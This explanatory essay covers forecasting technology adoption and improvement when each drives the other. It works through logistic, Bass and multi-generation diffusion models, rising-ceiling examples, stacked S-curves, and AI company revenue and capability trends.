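# Forecasting technology growth when adoption and improvement feed back on each other

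## What does it mean for adoption and improvement to feed back on each other?

Technology forecasting means estimating how widely a technology will spread, what it will cost and what it will be able to do in the future. Manufacturers rely on these estimates to decide how much capacity to build, and governments rely on them to plan power grids or regulation. Most forecasts deal with either adoption or improvement. Adoption happens when users take up a technology, and forecasters measure it in users, units or spending. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. Improvement is a change in the technology itself that makes it do more or cost less.

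Adoption and improvement can each happen without the other. Households may keep buying their first refrigerators for decades after the design has settled, and a laboratory may greatly improve a battery that nobody yet sells. In *An update on AI's most important number*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) expect that AI companies' revenue would still grow for a while through wider adoption alone if AI models stopped improving tomorrow.

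In many technologies, however, adoption and improvement drive each other. A better or cheaper product attracts more users, which leads to further improvements or lower prices. This is a feedback loop, a chain of causes in which a system's output later becomes one of its inputs.

Forecasters have often left out the feedback between adoption and improvement, partly because that makes the work much easier. Someone who predicts adoption can hold the product fixed and ask what share of its eventual buyers have already bought it. Someone who predicts improvement can extend the past trend over time without forecasting anything else. A forecast of cost that depends on production also needs a forecast of production, which in turn depends on cost. Economists made the same simplification. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, recounts that Robert Solow and others who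 built the standard model of economic growth in the 1950s and early 1960s treated technological progress as a function of time, determined outside the model. Kenneth Arrow (1971), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, which first appeared in 1962, called trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and objected that a government cannot use the passage of time as an instrument of policy.

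### Four channels from use to improvement

The most obvious way adoption feeds improvement is through sales, which pay for research and development and for the factories or data centres that let a company serve more customers. Sarah Friar, finance chief of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that adoption brings in revenue, which pays for the next round of computing capacity and research. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and revenue rose roughly in step. We can't tell from these figures which drove the other, and Friar herself believes that more capacity would have brought in customers faster. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), she lists private capital and commercial partnerships as sources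 of funding alongside product revenue, and includes user growth in the evidence on which the company bases its investments. Adoption can therefore also raise money for development before sales have earned it, by persuading investors that demand exists.

Producers also learn from producing, which Arrow called learning by doing. The classic case is the Horndal steelworks in Sweden. For 15 years from the mid-1930s, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, its owners invested in nothing beyond minor repairs and replacing broken equipment. Output per worker still rose by about 2 per cent a year, or roughly 35 per cent over the period. The replacement parts may explain a little of that, but economists credit most of it to experience. Arrow also drew on the finding that the labour needed to build an aircraft frame falls predictably as more are built, an early example of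 what is now called Wright's law. He took the research on learning to show that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. If so, how much producers learn depends on how much their work keeps changing as well as how much of it they do.

Use can also produce data for improving a technology. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and making no suggestion scores zero. A suggestion's expected score is therefore positive only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent, so training pushes the model to make no suggestion when it is less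 confident than that. Cursor releases the updated model, gathers new responses within about two hours, and trains again.

The resulting version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users gained mainly by seeing fewer bad suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a similar method produced a smaller gain for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, whose edits stayed in users' code at a rate 2.28 per cent higher.

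Usage data lets adoption improve a product only if the firm can apply what it learns from some customers to the product it offers others. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, give the smart thermostat as a counterexample. It mostly learns the habits of its own household, so more thermostats in other homes do little for that household. In the model that ZEW's *Data-enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* summarises, learning from customers raises demand for a firm's product, whereas traditional learning by doing lowers the cost of making it.

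Finally, a technology may help to develop its own successor. Engineers have long used existing computers to design new ones, and AI companies now use AI models in the research that produces the next models. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, where agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. People still set the priorities and judge the results. That ratio measures effort rather than progress. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives figures closer to results. The agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished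 models.

AI also helps improve hardware. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI models. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports that the chipmaker AMD achieved a 14 per cent gain in a combined measure of power, performance and chip area.

Unlike the others, this last channel does not need outside customers. A company can use a model in its own research before selling it to anyone. This matters for forecasting because improvement may then speed up without any change in public adoption figures.

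### Network effects

A product can also become more valuable because more people use it, even if the product itself doesn't improve. Economists call this a network effect, and the standard treatment is Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). Their first example is the telephone, whose usefulness to each subscriber depends on how many others have joined. Going from ten subscribers to twenty raises the number of possible pairs of callers from 45 to 190, with no change to the telephone itself. The effect can also be indirect. A buyer of a personal computer benefits from other buyers because a larger market attracts more software.

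In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that customer on its own, y is the number of users the customer expects it to have, and v(y) is the extra value those users create. A network effect changes v(y) but not r. The four channels above change the product or its cost. Improving the product raises r, and lowering its cost lets the producer charge less.

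The two kinds of growth look alike on a sales chart but behave differently when conditions change. If half of a telephone network's subscribers leave, the rest immediately lose much of its value, whereas workers at a steelworks that loses half its customers keep most of what they have learned. Hagiu and Wright observe that a network can go on creating value after its owner stops innovating. They cite Craigslist, a classified-advertising site where buyers and sellers attract each other. Learning from data, by contrast, stops when the firm stops working on it. Many large platforms both have networks and learn from data, and Hagiu and Wright suspect that observers often credit a platform's data with strength that comes from its network.

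### The vocabulary of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. A service with 1,000 users that grows by 50 per cent a year has 1,500 after one year, 2,250 after two and about 57,700 after ten. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is about 1.7 years. At 10 per cent a year, the doubling time would be a little over seven years.

No population of users is infinite, so adoption usually follows an S-curve: growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a ceiling. The commonest version is the logistic curve, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write as

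y′ = k (1 − y/L) y

where y is the number of users, y′ is the number added per unit of time, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. With a ceiling of one million users and an initial rate of 50 per cent a year, the equation gives these values:

| Users | Share of ceiling | Growth rate at that moment | New users per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 49.5% | 4,950 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 45% | 45,000 |
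| 500,000 | 50% | 25% | 125,000 |
| 900,000 | 90% | 5% | 45,000 |

The percentage growth rate falls from the beginning, but the number of new users in each period keeps rising until adoption reaches half the ceiling, the inflection point. In a market, the ceiling L is the level at which adoption would stop growing if the product stayed as it is. A cheaper or better product may well have a higher ceiling.

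Forecasters often draw growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth makes a straight line, and a faster rate makes a steeper one. The line bends upwards if the growth rate is rising and flattens as growth nears the ceiling of an S-curve.

Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. If a price cut of 1 per cent raises sales by 2 per cent, the elasticity of sales with respect to price is −2. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that elasticity is also the slope of the curve when both axes are logarithmic. A constant elasticity works as an exponent. With an elasticity of 0.5, quadrupling the cause doubles the effect, since 4 to the power 0.5 is 2.

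### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

Reinforcing feedback amplifies a change, as when new users recommend a product to their friends. Balancing feedback counteracts a change, as when each sale leaves one fewer person who has yet to buy. The logistic equation contains both. Multiplying by y makes growth increase with the number of users, while the factor (1 − y/L), which Sandberg and colleagues call the damping term, shrinks towards zero as the market fills.

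A reinforcing loop does not have to raise the growth rate, even with no ceiling in sight. Suppose that a product scores 100 on a quality index and is improving by 10 points a year. Better versions make further improvement easier, and the elasticity of the yearly gain with respect to the index is 0.5. By the time the index reaches 400, the yearly gain has doubled to 20 points, but the growth rate has halved from 10 to 5 per cent. An elasticity of exactly one would have held the rate at 10 per cent, and only a higher elasticity would have raised it. An elasticity above one is in essence the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour. They also remark that most technologies arguably have feedback loops of some kind, so finding one is weak evidence that growth will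 speed up, and it is more useful to estimate how strong the loop is.

Forecasters can seldom answer that question from early data, because growth that will soon level off and growth that will continue look much the same at the start. The product in the table, at 1 per cent of its ceiling, grows at 49.5 per cent a year. With no ceiling it would grow at 50 per cent, and ordinary noise in sales figures would hide the difference. Sandberg and colleagues show that there may be no difference at all. If damping sets in only once adoption passes half the ceiling, growth up to that point is purely exponential, and even perfect early data cannot distinguish a ceiling of one million users from a ceiling of ten million. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to such data will typically get an inflection point close to the present. With feedback, growth that starts the same way may also continue because improvement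 keeps raising the ceiling as adoption approaches it. You and Bye describe growth curves as often a series of stacked S-curves, and they leave open how many are still to come for AI.

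## How do the standard models of adoption work, and what do they hold fixed?

Most adoption forecasts use one of a few equations that engineers and marketing researchers had worked out by the early 1970s. Each describes a single S-curve for a product that does not change. Later versions allow for a falling price, a new generation replacing an old one, or a changing ceiling on adoption, but none of them includes the effect of adoption on improving the product.

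### The logistic curve and the Fisher–Pry model

The solution of the logistic equation gives the number of adopters S at any time t, which Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, write as

S(t) = m / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where m is the ceiling (Sandberg and colleagues' L), b is the growth rate and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption reaches half the ceiling when a + bt = 0. The curve is symmetrical around that point, so going from 10 to 50 per cent of the ceiling takes as long as going from 50 to 90.

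Adoption need not follow a symmetrical curve. The Gompertz curve has its inflection point at about 37 per cent of the ceiling. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological forecasting*, found 29 candidate models in the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection comes. The choice of model can greatly change the estimated ceiling. If yearly sales peak when a product has 100,000 users, a logistic curve implies a ceiling of 200,000 and a Gompertz curve implies about 272,000.

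Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, looked at new technologies that replace old ones. If the new technology's share of the market, f, follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, then

f / (1 − f) = e^(a + bt)

The left-hand side is the ratio of new to old, and it grows by the same percentage every year. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, which a forecaster can extend. If a technology takes four years to go from 1 to 10 per cent of its market, the ratio has risen elevenfold, so b is about 0.6 a year. The technology should reach 50 per cent 3.7 years later and 90 per cent 3.7 years after that.

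Fisher and Pry reported that the model fitted a wide variety of past substitutions remarkably well. Forecasters who use it don't have to estimate a ceiling, because they assume that the new technology will eventually take 100 per cent of the market. They also assume that it will keep gaining at the same rate whether or not it improves. To forecast unit sales, they need a separate forecast of the whole market. If the new technology is cheap enough to enlarge that market, its sales can keep growing long after its share has levelled off.

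### The Bass model

The logistic equation cannot explain how adoption begins, because a product with no users would never gain any. The marketing researcher Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, allowed for some purchases that do not depend on earlier buyers. He assumed that among people who have not yet bought, the chance of buying in a given period is

p + qF

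where F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. The innovation coefficient p covers people who buy on their own judgement or because of advertising. The imitation coefficient q covers the influence of earlier buyers. Multiplying by the share of people who have yet to buy gives the pace of adoption:

F′ = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Multiplying F by m, the number of people who will eventually buy, gives the number who have bought so far, and multiplying F′ by m gives the rate of sales. Liu (2002) notes in *Statistical Model for the Diffusion of Innovation and Its Applications* that the model reduces to the logistic curve when p is zero. When q is zero, sales decline from launch onward.

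The date of peak sales follows in two steps. Expanding the equation gives F′ = p + (q − p)F − qF², which is a parabola in F. It is highest where its slope, (q − p) − 2qF, is zero, so sales peak when the share of eventual buyers who have bought is

F* = (q − p) / 2q

That share is always below one half. The second step uses the solution of the equation for a product that starts with no buyers:

F(t) = (1 − e^−(p+q)t) / (1 + (q/p) e^−(p+q)t)

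Setting F(t) equal to F* and rearranging gives e^−(p+q)t = p/q, so the peak comes at

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

The sales rate at that moment is m(p + q)²/4q. If p is larger than q, the formula for the timing of the peak gives a negative value, and sales fall from launch. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn give blockbuster films as an example in *The Bass Model* (2007).

Liu cites a meta-analysis of 15 diffusion studies in which p averaged 0.03 and q averaged 0.38. With time in years and a ceiling of one million buyers, those values imply annual sales of 30,000 at launch and 57,000 after two years. Sales peak at about 110,600 a year after ln(12.67)/0.41 ≈ 6.2 years, when 46 per cent of eventual buyers have bought. At that point, imitation accounts for about 85 per cent of purchases. After ten years, 81 per cent of eventual buyers have bought.

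Halving p in this example would delay the peak by two years. Doubling m would double sales in every year without changing when they peak, because m does not appear in the formula for t*.

The model contains reinforcing feedback but holds the product fixed. According to Lilien and colleagues, it also assumes that the ceiling and the strength of imitation never change, that nobody buys twice, and that sales do not depend on whether people adopt related products.

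### How well the Bass model has performed

Bass tested his model on sales histories of 11 consumer durables. He used a regression that relates each year's sales, S(T), to the cumulative total at the end of the year before, Y(T−1), and its square:

S(T) = pm + (q − p) Y(T−1) − (q/m) Y(T−1)²

The three fitted coefficients determine p, q and m. Bass reported good predictions of the size and timing of the sales peak, and also made a long-range forecast for colour television sets. However, matching peaks in historical data is an easier test than predicting a future peak.

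Later work confirmed that the curve has roughly the right shape. In *Diffusion of New Products*, Mahajan, Muller and Bass (1995) concluded that the pattern repeats across many products, services and countries. Lilien and colleagues warn that most of the past data come from products that succeeded, so a forecaster who relies on them will tend to predict success for any new product.

Estimates of the parameters have held up less well. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance*, Schmittlein and Mahajan (1982) chose the parameters that made the observed sales of eight products most probable, and got better results than Bass's regression. In *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, Boswijk and Franses (2005) ran simulations in which two standard methods seriously overstated the precision of their estimates and gave biased estimates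 of some parameters. They found the same kind of bias in 12 series on the spread of compact discs.

Liu's estimates for IBM's first generation of mainframe computers show how much p can depend on the method. Bass's regression gave a p of 0.039 and a nonlinear method gave 0.015, although the two ceilings, 15,799 and 15,682 machines, agreed to within 1 per cent. Liu fitted the curves long after vacuum-tube computers had become obsolete. A forecaster working while a product is still taking off can't expect the ceilings to agree so closely.

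### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate early

Bass's regression helps explain why the ceiling, m, is hard to estimate from early sales. In the first term, m appears only multiplied by p, so we can estimate pm from early sales without knowing m. The second term does not contain m. Only the last term separates m from the other parameters, and it is very small while cumulative sales are far below the ceiling.

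The product in the example above has a ceiling of one million. A second product with a ceiling of two million, a p of 0.015 and a q of 0.365 has the same pm (30,000) and the same q − p (0.35), so their first two terms are identical.

| Years since launch | Buyers if the ceiling is 1 million | Buyers if the ceiling is 2 million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,800 | 35,800 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 85,100 | 86,000 | 1% |
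| 3 | 150,500 | 154,900 | 3% |
| 4 | 233,200 | 247,200 | 6% |
| 6 | 439,200 | 514,600 | 17% |
| 10 | 812,800 | 1,266,100 | 56% |

After three years, an error of a few per cent in the sales figures would hide a twofold difference in the ceiling. The gap becomes obvious only after about six years, when sales of the first product are about to peak. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on marketing research, lists this among the model's faults, because stable estimates require data on the peak, and anyone who has that data no longer needs the model.

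The estimates also tend to change as data are added. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, point out that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed, so the fitted curve often implies that the market is nearly full, no matter when the data end. They also note that estimates of q tend to fall as later data come in.

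A forecaster cannot simply raise every early estimate of the ceiling, though. *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates* (2002) reports, from simulations and 12 real data sets, that the estimate can drift up or down as data are added, depending on the shape of the true curve. It falls when adoption has a longer late tail than the Bass model allows.

Better search algorithms may help a little. Langrené and colleagues cite work in which a genetic algorithm, which searches by combining and mutating trial solutions, outperformed other methods when only sales from before the peak were available. But a better search only finds the best-fitting curve more reliably, which cannot help much when curves with very different ceilings fit almost equally well.

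The usual remedy is to take the ceiling from a source other than sales data. Lilien and colleagues recommend setting m with, for example, a survey of long-term purchase intentions, and using sales data to estimate only p and q. Bunea, Della Posta and colleagues (2019), in *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?*, could estimate the ceiling directly in only a few of 26 countries, so they used official installation targets instead. Either kind of ceiling can become outdated if the product is improving, because survey respondents can judge only the product and price they have in mind, and a government may well raise its target once the technology gets cheaper.

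### Adding price and advertising

Prices usually fall while a product spreads, yet the original Bass model fits many products without including price. Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, offer an explanation through the Generalised Bass model. It multiplies the chance of buying by a factor x(t):

chance of buying = (p + qF) x(t)

In the version that Lilien and colleagues present, x(t) is 1 plus α times the proportional change in price plus β times any proportional increase in advertising. If α is −1.5 and the price falls by 20 per cent in a year, x is 1.3, so people who have not yet bought do so at a 30 per cent higher rate.

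If the price falls by the same percentage every year, x stays constant. Multiplying p and q by this constant gives another ordinary Bass curve, so the original model fits just as well. With α at −1.5 and a price that falls by 10 per cent a year, a product with a p of 0.026 and a q of 0.33 has the same adoption curve as the original model gives for the average values of 0.03 and 0.38.

Estimates of p and q from past sales may already include the effect of falling prices. If they do, a forecaster who reuses them is assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that prices will keep falling at the same rate. Falling prices can also be mistaken for imitation. If richer households buy first and others follow as the price drops, sales can trace an S-curve even if no one is copying anyone else.

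A bigger limitation is that the Generalised Bass model holds the ceiling, m, fixed. A price cut makes people buy sooner, but the same number of people buy in the end. The model also takes improvement, in the form of lower prices, as an input, so the forecaster has to supply the future path of prices.

Bunea and colleagues instead used x(t) to represent temporary shocks such as public subsidies. An earlier study had applied the same approach to data up to 2006 and concluded that some solar markets, including Japan's, were already mature, but dramatic growth followed from 2007. Bunea and colleagues attribute that growth largely to policy and do not count the episode as a failure of the Bass model, but a forecaster who had relied on the earlier finding would have been badly wrong.

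### Successive generations

Many technologies improve in distinct steps, as when a new generation of computers replaces the last. John Norton and Bass extended the model in 1987 to cover this. In the notation of Langrené and colleagues, sales of two successive generations are

S₁ = b₁ F(t₁) [1 − F(t₂)]

S₂ = F(t₂) [b₂ + b₁ F(t₁)]

Here t₁ and t₂ are the times since each generation's launch, and F(t₂) is zero until the second launch. The first generation's potential, b₁, is its number of eventual adopters multiplied by how often they buy. The second generation adds new potential, b₂, and takes a growing share of the first generation's customers.

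Suppose b₁ is one million units a year, b₂ is 500,000, and the second generation arrives five years after the first. With average values of p and q, ten years after the first launch the first generation sells about 544,000 units a year and the second about 435,000. Sales of the first generation eventually fall to zero, while those of the second approach 1.5 million. A forecaster who fitted a single curve to the first generation would have expected sales to level off at one million.

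Of the standard models, this one comes closest to the stacked S-curves that You and Bye describe. But improvement again comes from outside the model, because the forecaster has to supply the launch date and extra potential of every future generation. In the equations, the second generation arrives on schedule even if the first sells too badly to pay for a successor.

### Ceilings that change over time

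Lilien and colleagues mention models in which the ceiling depends on falling prices, uncertainty about the technology's performance or growth in the number of potential customers. For example, if the elasticity of the ceiling with respect to price is −1.2, halving the price multiplies the ceiling by about 2.3. In the Generalised Bass model, the same price cut would only bring purchases forward. The forecaster still has to specify when the price will halve, unless the model also makes the price depend on how many units people have bought.

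Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, compared an ordinary logistic curve with a version that let the ceiling vary, the technology change and users abandon it. The second version better fit the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States. More flexible curves usually fit past data better, so this is only weak evidence that the flexible version would have produced better forecasts.

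Renato Guseo and Mariangela Guidolin, in *Modelling a dynamic market potential* (2009), generate the changing ceiling inside the model. They start from the idea that people can't buy a product until they know about it. Information spreads along its own Bass-type curve, G(t), and the ceiling at time t is

m(t) = K √G(t)

where K is the final ceiling. When G is 0.25, the ceiling is half of K. The number of adopters is m(t) multiplied by a second Bass curve, F(t), which describes adoption among people who know enough to buy. The ceiling rises because awareness spreads, while the product stays the same. Forecasters also still have to estimate K, which can be as hard to pin down from early data as m is in the original model.

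A more practical approach is to keep revising the estimates. Langrené and colleagues describe using Kalman filters, which adjust p, q and m after each new sales figure according to how far the last forecast missed. This can improve forecasts one period ahead. It helps less with longer forecasts, because the filter raises its estimate of the ceiling, m, only after sales have exceeded the forecast, and it doesn't model why the ceiling moved or whether it will move again.

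The table compares what each model holds fixed and how it treats improvement.

| Model | What it holds fixed | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Ceiling and growth rate | Ignored |
| Fisher–Pry | Complete substitution and the yearly growth in the ratio of new to old | Ignored |
| Bass | Ceiling, p and q | Ignored, though p and q may absorb a steady fall in price |
| Generalised Bass | Ceiling, p, q and the response to price and advertising | Supplied from outside, as a path of prices |
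| Norton–Bass | Each generation's launch date and potential | Supplied from outside, as a schedule of new generations |
| Ceiling that depends on price | The response of the ceiling to price | Supplied from outside, as a path of prices |
| Guseo–Guidolin | Final ceiling and the coefficients for information and adoption | Ignored; the ceiling rises as awareness spreads |

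## Why do those models fail when use improves the product?

In a model with a fixed ceiling, the size of the eventual market depends only on the product. If use makes the product better or cheaper, the eventual market also depends on how many people use it along the way. A ceiling estimated from early sales may then be right for the current product but far too low for later versions.

### A ceiling that rises with use

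An invented product can illustrate the problem. It starts with 10 users, and each year the number of users, N, follows a year-by-year version of the logistic equation:

N(next) = N + N(1 − N/M)

where M is the ceiling. The growth rate in any year is 1 − N/M. If M stays at 100, the product grows by 90 per cent in the first year, and growth then slows as the market fills.

Now suppose that use improves the product and a better product appeals to more people, so that

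M = 100 × (N/10)^b

The exponent b is the elasticity of the ceiling with respect to use. When b is zero, the ceiling stays at 100, and when b is 0.5, it doubles each time the number of users quadruples.

| Year | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 34.4 | 35.4 | 36.1 | 36.6 |
| 3 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| 4 | 81.5 | 112 | 130 | 140 |
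| 5 | 96.6 | 186 | 248 | 276 |
| 10 | 100 | 824 | 6,131 | 8,604 |
| Long run | Levels off at 100 | Levels off at 1,000 | Grows 90% a year for ever | Growth rate rises towards 100% a year |

After two years, the highest and lowest columns differ by less than 7 per cent, a gap that ordinary noise in the data could hide. After five years, the highest is almost three times the lowest.

When b is below 1, adoption levels off once the number of users catches up with the ceiling. Setting N equal to M gives the long-run level:

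N = 10 × 10^(1/(1 − b))

The process therefore determines the ceiling, which is very sensitive to b. Adoption levels off at 1,000 when b is 0.5, 100,000 when b is 0.75 and a million when b is 0.8. Even a forecaster who knew that b was between 0.45 and 0.55 could say only that adoption would level off between about 660 and 1,670.

When b is 1, the ceiling is always ten times the number of users, so growth never slows. When b is above 1, the ceiling grows faster than the number of users. The growth rate still can't pass 100 per cent, because in this equation improvement raises the ceiling but doesn't make people adopt faster. No real market could keep b at 1 or more indefinitely, since it would run out of people or money.

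A forecaster can sometimes calculate b from two other elasticities. Suppose cost and price fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, an example of Wright's law, and the elasticity of the ceiling with respect to price is −1.2. If each user buys one unit, each doubling of use multiplies the ceiling by 0.8^−1.2, or about 1.31, so b is about 0.39 and adoption would level off at around 430. If the price elasticity were −2, b would be 0.64 and adoption would level off at around 6,400.

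Suppose b is 0.5, but the forecaster assumes a fixed ceiling and estimates it each year from the latest growth rate. The estimates for the first five years are 100, 138, 188, 253 and 335. Each is correct for the product as it was at the start of that year, but all are far below 1,000. At the end of the second year, the forecaster would expect 125 users by the fifth year, but there would be 186. The steady upward revisions should be a warning, but estimated ceilings also drift in ordinary markets, so the forecaster could easily blame the revisions on poor data.

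Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, also let the ceiling rise, but along its own S-curve, which represents new technologies that lift a limit on growth. When they applied the model to the populations of England and Japan, a single change of limit in each country appeared to account for two pulses of growth. Their ceiling depends only on time, whereas in the example above it rises only because people use the product.

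### Assuming too much feedback

If a forecaster sees 90 per cent growth in the first year and assumes that b is 1 when it is really zero, the forecast for year five is 248 users, but there are only 97. By year ten the forecast is too high by a factor of about 61. Assuming that b is zero when it is really 1 would make the forecast too low by the same factor.

The early evidence against this forecast is weak. In year two the forecaster expects 36.1 users and sees 34.4, a shortfall of 5 per cent. Growth rates show the problem sooner than totals do:

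| Growth during | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Year 2 | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| Year 3 | 66% | 81% | 90% |
| Year 4 | 43% | 75% | 90% |
| Year 5 | 19% | 67% | 90% |

By the third year the differences are large enough to detect despite a fair amount of noise. Real cases are harder because the forecaster also has to estimate how fast the product would grow in an empty market, and improvement is seldom as smooth as in this equation.

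### Stacked S-curves

When a product improves in steps, a new version can open a market that the old one could not reach. Adoption spreads through that market along an S-curve, and another version may then open the next market. Total adoption is the sum of these S-curves, so it can keep growing even though each curve levels off. If each new market is ten times the size of the last and opens three years later, the total grows by about 115 per cent a year on average. That average depends on the size and spacing of the steps, and a forecaster can't learn either from the current curve.

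*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which scores how far companies have put AI to use, calls the error of fitting one logistic curve to such a sequence "low ceiling bias". It replaces the single curve with three, for older machine learning and automation, for generative and agentic AI, and for autonomous AI. But the three ceilings, 4, 3.5 and 2.5, add up to 10, the ceiling of the single curve, so the new version changes the path but not the end point. Stacking curves corrects a low ceiling only if the forecaster has a reason independent of the curves to expect a certain number of further steps.

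Steps can also multiply each other's effects. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply this idea to AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, here 50 per cent. The research organisation METR had reported that time horizons doubled every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues treat a model's capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the training that teaches it to reason step by step.

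They prove a general result for a simplified case in which the S-curves are evenly spaced in time. If there are three curves and each grows at a rate of 1 early on, their product at first grows at a rate of 3. The rate falls to about 2 after the first curve bends and about 1 after the second, and growth stops only after the last one bends. In the version they fit to AI data, the reasoning curve adds nothing until reasoning models exist. It can then offset the slowdown in the first curve, so the total can look exponential throughout. On this view, exponential growth lasts only while new breakthroughs keep arriving.

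Ge and colleagues also fitted one S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. Its inflection point fell in June 2025, five months before the newest model in the data was released. The curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons, so it was not trying to minimise that error. METR went on adding models to its chart until May 2026, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which criticises the chart in other ways, describes the full series as an exponential increase. Ge and colleagues had offered their curve only as a plausible alternative and said that data alone could not settle the matter. Sandberg and colleagues would expect almost any growth data to produce an S-curve that fits well and bends close to the present, whether or not growth is about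 to slow.

### Growth from progress and growth from diffusion

In an August 2026 analysis, You and Bye ask how much of AI companies' revenue growth comes from progress (better models) and how much from diffusion (more use of existing models). Diffusion slows considerably after a few years, but progress can keep revenue growing as long as models keep improving. They think a forecast depends most on whether each new level of capability starts its own diffusion curve or AI as a whole is filling up a single market.

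Suppose that in the rising-ceiling example, with b at 0.5, all improvement stops in year five, when the product has 186 users. The ceiling is then 432, so diffusion alone would still raise adoption to 432 users. Growth beyond that, up to the long-run level of 1,000, requires a better product. For several years after year five, a forecaster looking only at user numbers would still see healthy growth and might not notice that improvement had stopped.

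OpenAI's revenue history looks like at least two stacked curves. You and Bye describe GPT-3, its language model before ChatGPT, as a niche product that earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised revenue more than tenfold, to a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023. Revenue then grew more slowly, tripling in 2024. You and Bye link the industry's faster growth in 2026 to coding agents, which seem to have become good enough for much wider use in late 2025.

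If growth comes in steps like these, a slowdown is only weak evidence that the whole stack is levelling off. Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in July 2025. A single trend fitted to all the data since revenue reached $1 billion a year showed growth of about 10× a year, compared with 7× after July. Revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that quarterly growth fell from more than 100 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45 per cent in the third. This drop could be the end of the coding-agent curve, a pause before another curve, or the start of a general slowdown.

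Customer data can narrow the explanation a little. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent. By the usual definition, this means customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much as they did then, so new customers can't account for most of the growth. But existing customers may be spending more because better models can do more of their work (progress) or because more of their employees have started using models that were already good enough (diffusion), and retention figures don't separate the two. A forecaster would learn more by tracking what customers spend on older models after a new one comes out.

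### The reference class of fast-growing companies

A forecaster can also use a base rate instead of a growth curve. The base rate is how often companies of a certain size, the reference class, have grown at a certain rate. You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100 per cent a year. A company that has recently been doubling or tripling its revenue would therefore seem to be about to slow down.

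*The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) gives figures for the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value from 1950 to 2015. The table shows the share whose sales grew by more than 45 per cent a year after inflation.

| Sales at the start | Over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7–1.25 billion | 6.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| $2–3 billion | 4.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
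| $7–12 billion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

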